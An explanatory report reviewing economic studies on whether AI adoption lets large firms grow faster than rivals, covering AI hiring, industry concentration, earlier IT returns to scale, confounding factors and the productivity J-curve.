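Revenue per employee can also mislead when a firm contracts out most of its work. Suppose a company has two employees and $5 million in revenue, or $2.5 million per employee. It spends $2.5 million on advertising, $2 million on contractors who do the work of 20 people, and $300,000 on AI and other software, leaving a profit of $200,000, a 4% margin. Counting the contractors, 22 people produce the revenue, or about $227,000 each. A firm with 22 employees and the same revenue and costs would look quite ordinary.

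## Do AI investments let large firms grow faster than their rivals?

AI investments probably helped large firms grow faster than their rivals before generative AI. Among American listed companies, the larger firms that hired more AI specialists between 2010 and 2018 grew faster in sales, staff and market value, while the smallest had no measurable gains. It is too early to tell whether AI that any firm can rent will shift market shares in the same way.

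A firm can gain market share without becoming more productive. Suppose a company sells $600 million a year and its only rival sells $400 million. The company uses AI to develop new products, and its sales and workforce both grow by 20% while the rival's sales stay the same. The company's market share rises from 60% to about 64%, but its sales per worker don't change.

### Counting AI specialists

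Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, had no direct record of what firms spent on AI, so they counted AI-skilled workers instead. They used 180 million American job advertisements and the career histories of 535 million people worldwide, in three steps:

1. For each of about 15,000 skills in the advertisements, they calculated how often an employer asking for that skill also asked for AI or one of its core fields, such as machine learning. The figure was 90% for TensorFlow, a tool for building AI models, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office.
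2. They searched the career histories for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI, looking at job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications and awards.
3. They divided each firm's number of AI workers by its total number of workers in the US.

AI workers made up only 0.04% of employees at listed firms in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, the median firm's share did not rise, while a firm at the 99th percentile added 2.2 percentage points.

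This measure suits a period when firms that wanted AI usually needed specialists to build or adapt it. It would miss a company today whose staff all use a chatbot. Babina and colleagues also counted workers who mentioned purchased AI products such as IBM Watson, which hardly changed the results.

### Faster growth, but no clear gain in productivity

The main analysis covers 1,052 firms outside the technology sector and compares each firm's change in AI workers with its growth over the same eight years. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers went with about 19.5% more sales (about 2% a year), 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. The quarter of firms that invested most in AI grew their sales by 31% more than the rest. Babina and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the return on hiring AI staff alone, because firms that launch new products also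 pay for equipment, materials and other workers.

Firms that invested more in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their extra growth appeared only two to three years after the investment. This counts against the explanation that they invested more because they were already growing fast and had more money. Babina and colleagues also tested this explanation with an instrumental variable based on where firms recruited. Some universities were strong in AI research before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI graduates. Firms that already hired from those universities found it easier to get AI staff once demand took off around 2012. With the fullest set of controls, this method gives a 32% gain in sales, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the first one.

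Costs grew almost as fast as sales. Sales per worker rose by 1.3% and revenue-based TFP fell by 0.3%, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The likely range for sales per worker runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 6%, so a modest gain is still possible. The sales growth seems to have come from new products. Firms that invested more in AI registered about 13% more trademarks and obtained over 20% more patents on products, but no more on production methods.

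Later researchers disagree more about productivity than about growth. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) studied 2,600 listed American firms with patents from 2011 to 2021, and estimate that AI raised TFP by 8.87% at adopters and lowered it by 0.7% at non-adopters. Their sample excludes firms that never patent and runs three years longer, and either might explain the difference. The small loss at non-adopters could mean that adopters take business from them. Morse and Nain (2026) also found faster growth in output and employment at firms that absorb AI into their innovation, but they attribute it to better production methods as well as new products.

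### Which firms grew

Babina and colleagues divided the firms in each sector into thirds by number of employees in 2010. The table shows the approximate percentage growth associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI workers, after controls.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employees | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
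| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

The gap between the smallest and largest thirds of firms is too wide to be explained by chance, but the gap between the middle and largest thirds could be, at least for sales. There the gap is two points, and the standard errors are five and nearly eight. Nearly all of the advantage therefore separates the smallest third from the other two. Leaving out the largest 1% or 5% of firms barely changed the average effect, so a few very large firms did not produce it.

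Larger firms grew more from a given amount of AI investment, and they also invested more. A firm whose 2010 sales were one standard deviation higher than another's increased its share of AI workers by 23% of a standard deviation more over the next eight years.

The result for the smallest third may partly reflect how hard AI is to measure in a small workforce. The sample includes firms with as few as 20 recorded American workers. If such a firm hires one AI specialist, the AI share of its workforce rises by five percentage points, more than twice the rise at the 99th percentile of all firms. If the hire is not a specialist but has a job description that mentions machine learning, the measured rise is an error, and such errors pull the estimate towards zero. All the firms are also listed companies, so the result is weak evidence about small businesses such as shops or local builders.

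### A second study of the same data

*Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics* (Gozen, Gunes and Karaca, 2025), a briefing paper for the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, reports that AI has a positive effect on sales for firms of every size, but a smaller one for larger firms. The paper describes its findings as preliminary. It matched firms that employed AI workers with firms of similar size, age, profit markup and market valuation that did not. Firms with AI workers had 18.6% higher sales, and the advantage lasted for at least five years.

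Both teams used the dataset that Babina and colleagues published, so the data source and period cannot explain much of the disagreement. Their methods differ in several ways.

| | Babina and colleagues | Gozen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–2018 | 2007–2018, without 2008 and 2009 |
| Technology firms | Left out of the main results | Included |
| AI measure behind the main result | Change in the share of AI workers | Whether the firm employs AI workers |
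| Comparison | Growth over eight years | Matched firms with and without AI workers |
| Size groups | Thirds of each sector by employees in 2010 | No cutoffs given |
| Effect on sales by size | None in the smallest third, similar in the other two | Positive throughout, smaller for larger firms |

How a study measures AI adoption probably matters most. One AI specialist is 1% of the workforce at a firm with 100 employees and 0.001% at a firm with 100,000, but a yes-or-no measure counts both firms simply as adopters. If growth depends on the share of AI specialists, the larger firm should gain almost nothing from its one specialist, and many such firms would lower the average for large adopters. Babina and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing equal changes in the share.

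The definition of size could also hide a pattern that both studies share. Gozen and colleagues say that the effect tapers for very large firms and for those that already employ many AI workers. The largest third of a sector includes both giants and merely big companies, so returns could rise from small to medium-sized firms and then level off or fall near the top. The middle and largest thirds already have similar results. The studies still conflict on the smallest firms, which gain in one but not the other. Before adding their controls, Babina and colleagues found a gain of 4.6% for the smallest third, which suggests that the result for these firms depends on the method.

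Exporting complicates the comparison further. Gozen and colleagues found that small firms gained mainly in domestic sales and large firms mainly in foreign sales. Exporters gained more overall, but it is unclear how much more because the briefing describes the difference in two ways. It says the exporters' gain was 25% larger, which would turn 18.6% into about 23%, and also that they gained an additional 26%, which would bring the total to nearly 45%. *Learning by AI*, by Antoniades, He and colleagues, offers a possible reason for the advantage. It tracks AI hiring in sales, marketing and analytics among exporters in China. In its model, AI helps a firm work out what unfamiliar customers want, and an exporter has more unfamiliar customers than a firm selling at home.

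Babina and colleagues provide stronger evidence on size than Gozen and colleagues, because only Babina and colleagues publish estimates with margins of error for each group. Still, the disagreement between the two studies is a reason not to assume that the advantage keeps growing with size.

### Industry concentration

If AI helps larger firms grow more, industries that invest heavily in it should become more concentrated, with a few firms making a larger share of the sales. Babina and colleagues tested this across 275 industries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which sums the squares of all firms' market shares. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 0.30. If the leader grows to 43% and the others shrink in proportion, the index rises to 0.31.

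Industries with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI workers had concentration indexes that rose by about 0.012 more between 2010 and 2018, and their top firms' market shares rose by 1.4 percentage points more. Both estimates are only weakly significant with controls. Total sales and employment in these industries also grew faster, so the leaders did not gain simply by taking business from listed rivals.

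Listed companies report worldwide sales, so a firm can look more dominant because it sells more abroad. This matters if large firms gain mostly in foreign markets, as Gozen and colleagues found. Babina and colleagues therefore also used the US Economic Census, which includes private companies. Between 2012 and 2017, the link between AI and the index was stronger in those data and the four largest firms' combined share rose too, so foreign sales are unlikely to explain the whole result. The industries that invested in AI may have been changing in other ways, and Babina and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the concentration.

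### What happened with earlier computing

Software and computers raised the same question a generation earlier, so economists have had longer to study it. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2020) used French company records from 1990 to 2007 and found that firms devote a larger share of their resources to information technology (IT) as they grow. Firms with over 5,000 workers held about €300 more software per worker than firms with up to five, when the average across all firms was €82.

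They think that large firms need more IT because they are harder to coordinate. The owner of one shop can look at the shelves, while a chain with 60 shops needs a common system for stock, orders and accounts. Cheaper IT then shifts sales towards large firms in four steps:

1. The price of IT falls. In France, the cost of using computing equipment fell by more than half relative to other capital between 1990 and 2015.
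2. Every firm's costs fall, but they fall most where IT makes up a larger share of costs, which is at large firms.
3. Large firms cut their prices by more, and customers switch to them.
4. Large firms' share of the market rises. They spend less of their income on wages, which pulls down labour's share of the industry's income, but in the model cheaper IT also raises that share within each firm. In the French data the two movements roughly cancelled out, and labour's share hardly changed.

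The second step depends on how spending on IT varies with output. Leaving out differences in how well each firm uses IT, the model has

cost of IT / cost of other inputs = (W × Y^ε)^(1−σ),

where W is the relative price of IT, Y is output, ε measures how much the need for IT grows with output and σ measures how easily a firm can swap IT for other inputs. Lashkari and colleagues estimate ε at 0.39 and σ at 0.22. Ten times the output therefore doubles the ratio.

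As a simplified example, suppose IT makes up 10% of a large firm's costs and 2% of a small firm's, and the price of IT halves. If both firms keep using the same amount of IT, the large firm's costs fall by 5% and the small firm's by 1%. In the model, a firm sells about 5% more for each 1% cut in its price. If both firms pass on the savings to customers, the large firm's revenue rises by about 18% relative to the small firm's. If the two had split the market equally, their shares would become 54% and 46%.

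In the full model, falling IT prices explain about half of the rise in French concentration between 1990 and 2007, when the top 1% of firms in each industry raised their share of sales by about eight percentage points. They explain only about half as much in a version where large firms need no more IT than small ones. In the published article, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) attribute "much of" the change to IT prices.

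A fixed cost of adopting IT would produce a similar pattern, but its effect fades as firms grow. Lashkari and colleagues found that the link between size and software held about equally well among small and large firms, so they prefer coordination as the explanation.

Findings differ on whether large firms spend more on IT. *The Return on Information Technology* (2019), an article republished by Naked Capitalism, reports that large firms do not invest a larger share of revenue in IT, and that this is why they earn more on each euro invested. An extra €1 of IT capital adds €2.55 to value added at firms with more than 250 employees and €0.92 at firms with fewer than five. Whether large firms buy more IT or get more from what they buy, they would benefit more than small firms when IT gets cheaper.

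American evidence points the same way. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, followed about 5,000 firms in US Census records and describe the result as "scale without mass", because IT raised sales more than employment. They think IT lets a firm copy the routines of its best site to all the others. In a summary of an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang cite CVS, which rolled out a digital system across 4,000 pharmacies. They divided each industry into fifths by sales and found that the effect of IT on revenue rose with each step up in size and was statistically significant only for larger firms. The percentage effect on employment was greater at smaller firms.

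Slides by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) show that concentration rose faster in industries where IT spending grew faster between 2004 and 2013. To argue that IT was the cause, they use the share of each industry's workers who sit at work as an instrument, since desk workers are more likely to use computers. But industries with many desk workers, such as finance, differ from those with few, such as construction, in many other ways that could affect concentration, so the instrument is open to doubt.

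Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI in the 2010s increased sales and staff at about the same rate. Earlier IT had let firms increase sales without a matching increase in staff.

### Why rented AI may work differently

Cheaper IT favoured large firms because they used proportionally more of it, but they don't spend proportionally more on rented AI. The median budgets in the executive survey equal 0.51% of the cost of a $69,565 worker at small firms and 0.37% at large ones. Halving AI prices would therefore save small firms 0.26% of labour costs and large firms 0.19%. Even if labour were the only cost, the same calculation as before shows that the small firm's sales would rise by less than 0.3% relative to the large firm's. Cheaper subscriptions alone will hardly change market shares.

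A rented AI tool gives no firm a lead, because its rivals can rent it too. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2017) found a strong link between rising concentration in the US and proprietary IT, which could make the leading firms more productive than the rest. The AI specialists that Babina and colleagues counted often built or adapted systems for their own employers, which is closer to proprietary IT than to a chatbot subscription.

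Large firms could keep an advantage even if they rent their AI model, because they can reuse a procedure across many sites. Suppose a pharmacy chain works out how an AI agent should handle repeat prescriptions, including which cases a pharmacist must check. The chain can use that procedure at 4,000 counters, while an independent pharmacy that does the same work can use it at one. The chain's lead would last only until a software supplier sold a similar procedure to the independents.

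AI could even make firms smaller. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang point out that IT lowers both the cost of dealing with outsiders and the cost of coordinating a large organisation. A company that can cheaply find, instruct and check outside suppliers has less reason to do everything itself. AI agents might strengthen either effect, and it is unclear from theory which will be stronger.

### Concentration since generative AI

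Generative AI has had little time to change market shares. In the data for the 2010s, growth followed investment by two to three years. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, the share of S&P 500 companies using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, so most of those using it adopted it too recently for a similar effect to show. The next Economic Census, which is held every five years, covers 2027.

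Data up to 2025 provide only indirect evidence. Among technology firms in the S&P 500, heavier users of AI had a higher Tobin's q (market value relative to assets), but this link did not appear in other sectors. The higher valuations may mean that investors expect these firms to grow, but they don't measure actual growth and could reflect the boom in AI stocks.

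## Is firm size the cause, or something that comes with it?

Large firms' apparent advantage comes at least partly from things they tend to have, such as skilled staff and good digital systems. When OECD researchers controlled for those two factors, AI users' productivity lead was no longer statistically significant in eight of ten countries. No study has yet measured the effect of size alone with all such factors held constant.

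Large firms differ from small ones in several ways that could affect what they get from AI:

- Productivity: efficient firms may adopt AI first, so adopters were ahead before they started.
- Skills and systems: large firms employ more technical specialists and keep more of their records in digital form.
- Management: they are more likely to set targets and track results, which helps them notice whether a new tool works.
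- Finance: they can borrow more easily and survive a failed project.
- Industry: they may be more common in industries where AI is more useful.
- Age: they are usually older, which may make AI harder to fit in.

### How a missing factor can look like an effect of size

Suppose AI raises productivity by 5% at firms that keep all their records in one digital system and by 1% at firms with scattered records, whatever their size.

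| | Large adopters | Small adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with one system | 5% | 5% |
| Gain with scattered records | 1% | 1% |
| Share of firms with one system | 80% | 30% |
| Average gain | 4.2% | 2.2% |

A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that size adds two percentage points. In general,

apparent effect of size = true effect of size + effect of the missing factor × difference in how common it is.

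Here that is 0 + 4 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 2 points. A missing factor can also hide an advantage. If old firms gained 3 points less from AI than young ones, and old firms made up 70% of large adopters but 30% of small ones, leaving out age would make the effect of size look 1.2 points smaller than it is.

However, controlling for a factor can also remove a real effect of size. If a firm with 30 employees could buy the same record system as a firm with 300, the return depends on the system rather than on size. If only the larger firm can afford the system, growth raises the return from AI, but a study that controls for record systems would show no effect of size.

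### What survives the controls

Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, ran the same statistical code on official surveys from 11 countries to compare firms that use AI with those that don't. AI users tended to be more productive, especially the largest ones. Technical skills, fast internet connections and other digital technologies appeared to explain much of their lead.

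*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) extended this work to 15 countries with data from 2017 to 2023. AI users' productivity lead over other firms ranged from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium and was larger among large firms. With controls for skills and digital technology, the lead remained statistically significant in only two of the ten countries where this could be tested.

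A lead that is no longer statistically significant may still exist, since a 7.7% lead could shrink to 4% and be too small for the data to distinguish from zero. Some firms may also have trained staff or bought software so that they could use AI, in which case the controls remove part of AI's effect. The result concerns AI users in general, so it suggests, but does not prove, that the same factors explain large users' extra lead.

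Size has a clearer link with adoption. Calvino and colleagues found that large firms were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than small firms with similar characteristics, though the gap ranged from 5 to 37 points across countries. Other traits matter too. In *Adoption of AI by Firms*, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025) found in German data that firms that did continuous research and development were 15 percentage points more likely to adopt AI. Larger and younger firms were also more likely to adopt.

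Evidence on whether more productive firms adopt AI first is mixed. The Banque de France cites research on French firms in 2018 to 2020 in which AI adopters were larger and more productive than other firms. In Britain, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) found in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* that AI users and non-users had almost identical productivity in 2023. Firms with higher scores for structured management, such as regular performance reviews and promotion on merit, were more likely to use AI. By 2025, 44% of British firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 26% of those with fewer than 50. Higher productivity before adoption is therefore unlikely to explain the size gap in Britain.

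In American factories, most of the apparent benefit of AI came from comparing different kinds of plant. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and scored each plant on an index of AI use. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added when the only control was their use of other data analysis tools. The gap fell to 0.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after adding controls for computer systems, number of employees, industry, energy use and whether the plant's owner had other plants.

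The market value of the largest American companies follows a similar pattern. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, companies with AI deep in their operations had a Tobin's q about 2.7 times that of companies with little or no AI. That comparison mixes companies that have always differed, such as software makers and power utilities. When each company is compared with itself over time, allowing for changes common to all companies in a year, deep AI adoption is associated with a 5% lower Tobin's q, a difference that is not statistically significant.

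Among technology firms, a gap of about 15% remained, but it largely disappeared once Yu and colleagues controlled for sector-wide changes. Investors may therefore have been rewarding technology firms in general, regardless of what they did with AI. The researchers also found that highly valued companies were more likely to adopt AI, which they see as a sign that high valuations lead to adoption.

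A firm's technical field is another factor whose effect can be mistaken for that of size. Zeng and colleagues controlled for the size of Chinese listed firms, measured by total assets, and still found that the return depended on how ready the field was for AI. In the least ready fields, more AI capability was associated with lower productivity. The main estimates are very small, though. For the same AI capability, labour productivity was only 0.03 standard deviations higher in the most ready fields than in the least ready ones. When the researchers used local government support for AI as an instrumental variable, the estimates were 10 to 20 times larger, so it is uncertain how much the field matters.

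### The productivity J-curve

Even if AI eventually raises a firm's productivity, productivity may fall first because the firm has to retrain staff, reorganise work and sometimes run old and new processes side by side. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

McElheran and colleagues found signs of both the fall and the recovery. At the plants surveyed in 2021, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 1.3% lower TFP after all controls. To deal with selection, they used as an instrument whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants without that barrier used slightly more AI (0.08 standard deviations), and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. Attributing that whole gap to AI use implies that one standard deviation more AI use lowers labour productivity by about 54%. A separate estimate using the same instrument gives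 a 44% fall in TFP.

Both figures are a poor guide to what a typical plant should expect. They describe the roughly 3% of plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, and dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error by about 12. Such an error could arise if managers who have looked closely at AI are more likely to notice that they lack expertise and also run better plants. But in workshops that make small custom orders, and in firms with a single plant, the barrier made no difference to AI use and productivity did not differ significantly either, which counts against this explanation.

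A second dataset gives more modest figures. It compares about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with themselves in 2012, when almost none used AI. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity. Among firms that survived until 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. Revenue per worker is not the same measure as productivity, but a 0.3% gain is far too small to offset a 2% loss. The gains may also be overstated, because they exclude firms that closed.

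The losses depended heavily on a firm's age. The table uses the study's estimates to show the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use for firms of four ages.

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Revenue growth, 2017–2021 | Growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
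| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

In the first period, the estimated effect turns from a gain to a loss when firms are about 13 years old. In the second, the effect on revenue turns negative only at about 40 years. Old firms therefore seem to recover, but slowly. Similarly, the JPMorganChase Institute found that small businesses aged eight or more had no significant revenue gain from AI.

Factories at least 25 years old also stopped using management practices that had worked for them, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains roughly half of the TFP loss at those factories.

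The study has no separate estimates for small and large firms. All its main regressions control for the number of employees, so differences in size don't explain the differences by age. Its closest evidence on scale comes from a comparison within firms that own several plants. A plant's labour productivity was about 40% higher when the firm's other plants used more AI. The size of that estimate is doubtful because it relies on a version of the same instrument, but the direction makes sense. Lessons from a difficult start at one plant can help the others, as the pharmacy chain could reuse its procedure at every counter.

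Comparing firms too soon after they adopt AI can therefore give the wrong answer about the effect of size. Suppose a small, young firm and a large, old one adopt AI on the same day, and their productivity changes as follows compared with not adopting.

| Year after adoption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small young firm | −1% | +1% | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| Large old firm | −4% | −2% | +2% | +5% | +6% |

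After one year, AI seems to hurt large firms more. After three years, size seems not to matter, and after five, the large firm gains three times as much as the small one. The large firm's losses in the first two years add up to 6%, so its total gain passes the small firm's only in the fifth year, later than its yearly gain does.

The factory data end before generative AI became common. A rented chatbot requires less reorganisation than a new production line, so its dip may be shorter and shallower. Still, data on large American companies up to 2025 show a similar dip. Outside the technology sector, companies that were testing AI in particular products or processes had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than companies with little or no AI, while those with AI deep in their operations had much higher margins. Revenue per employee was about 4% lower at the testing stage and no different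 from non-adopters at the deepest stage. Productivity therefore shows a dip and a recovery, but no gain.

### When size gets in the way

Large organisations have their own obstacles to using AI, which may explain why larger public companies use ChatGPT less per employee. One is that more people have to approve each project. If five managers must agree and each independently approves 80% of proposals, only 33% go ahead, compared with 80% when one owner decides. If each decision takes three weeks, the large firm also waits 15 weeks instead of three. Requiring approval can also prevent bad decisions, however. The weaker business owners in the Kenyan trial, who cut prices on the AI's advice, might have done better if someone else could have stopped them.

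Direct measurements of the burden of approval are hard to find. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which examines how AI know-how moves between firms when skilled workers change jobs, describes lean firms with few layers of managers as drivers of AI diffusion and productivity gains. That fits the argument, but such firms may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of people they attract.

Old computer systems are a second obstacle. Among the American factories, AI use rose with spending on cloud computing but was not linked to the value of the computers and servers a plant owned. A large firm may therefore have spent far more on technology than a small one and still have little that helps with AI. Kristina McElheran, the study's lead author, told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, especially in established firms. This obstacle comes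 with age more than with size, so a small, old firm may face it when a large, young firm does not.

Third, trials of AI may never spread to the rest of the company. About 61% of S&P 500 companies were exploring or piloting AI in 2025, judging by their annual reports. Yu and colleagues give the shares by industry:

| Industry | Piloting AI | Using it in production | Deep in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
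| Banks | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Insurers | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| Retailers | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Software and services | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Yearly scores for individual companies help show whether a company is stuck at the pilot stage or moving towards wider use, which one year's figures cannot show. Bank of America was at the pilot stage in every year from 2019 to 2025 except 2023, when it scored lower. Automatic Data Processing, a payroll company, was also at that stage from 2019 to 2022 but had AI deep in its operations from 2023 onwards, so a long pilot can end in wide use. The scores depend on how companies describe themselves, so a bank that writes cautiously about AI may be further along than its score indicates.

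Yu and colleagues suggested but did not test several reasons why AI tools may go little used in large companies. Technical departments may build tools that business teams find too generic, the two sides may have different incentives, and staff may worry about who is responsible for mistakes. About three-quarters of the smaller firms in the OECD's latest survey were also at an early stage, so slow progress beyond that point isn't unique to large companies.

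### Comparisons that would isolate size

One way to isolate the effect of size is to compare adopters that are alike in everything except scale. Researchers could pair an adopter with 40 employees and one with 400 in the same industry, with similar ages, shares of technical staff and management scores before either adopted AI. They would also need a similar non-adopter of each size, because large and small firms may grow at different rates without AI. If productivity rose by 6% at the large adopter and 2% at its non-adopting match, the gain from AI would be 4 percentage points. If the small pair's figures were 5% and 2%, the gain would be 3 points, and the one-point difference would be the estimated effect of size.

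Few such matches exist between very small and very large firms, where they matter most. Few firms with 20 employees have the data specialists and record systems of a firm with 20,000, so researchers could compare firms of similar size much more reliably than very small firms with very large ones. Matching also cannot account for traits that surveys miss, such as an owner's ambition.

A randomised trial would deal with selection better. Researchers would divide firms into size classes, offer AI to a random half of each class, and compare the two halves to measure the effect of the offer at each size. Size would still not be random, so a larger gain among large firms could come from their skills or systems rather than their size.

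Researchers could test this by offering AI to firms at random, then offering a random subset of the firms that receive it help with record systems and training. The table shows invented results.

| Gain compared with no offer | Small firms | Large firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| AI and help with systems and training | 4% | 5% | 1 point |

In this example, lack of systems and training explains two of the three points. The remaining point could come from size or from something the help did not cover, such as access to finance.

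A trial that offers AI to firms at random can still mislead if it is short. McElheran and colleagues point out that firms given AI at random might not show a realistic average effect, because the gains depend on how each firm adjusts. A trial would have to run for several years and keep counting firms that stopped using AI or closed. It would also have to offer AI to whole companies, since a trial in one department would miss both the approvals needed to spread AI and the lessons one site can pass to another.

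The number of firms needed is the largest obstacle. Suppose again that productivity growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 points and that large firms gain 3 points more from AI than small firms do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,100 firms in each of four groups: large and small, with and without the offer. If only half of the firms took up the offer, the measurable difference would halve and researchers would need four times as many firms, or about 12,500 per group. The two groups of large firms would then total about 25,000.

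A software supplier could run a cheaper trial by switching on an AI feature for a random half of its customers in each size group. Every firm that received the feature would get the same tool at the same price, and if the software were an accounting program, it would already record each customer's sales and costs. The trial would miss the largest companies, which often run custom systems, but it could cover firms with anywhere from a handful of employees to several hundred, where many of the size cutoffs in existing studies fall.
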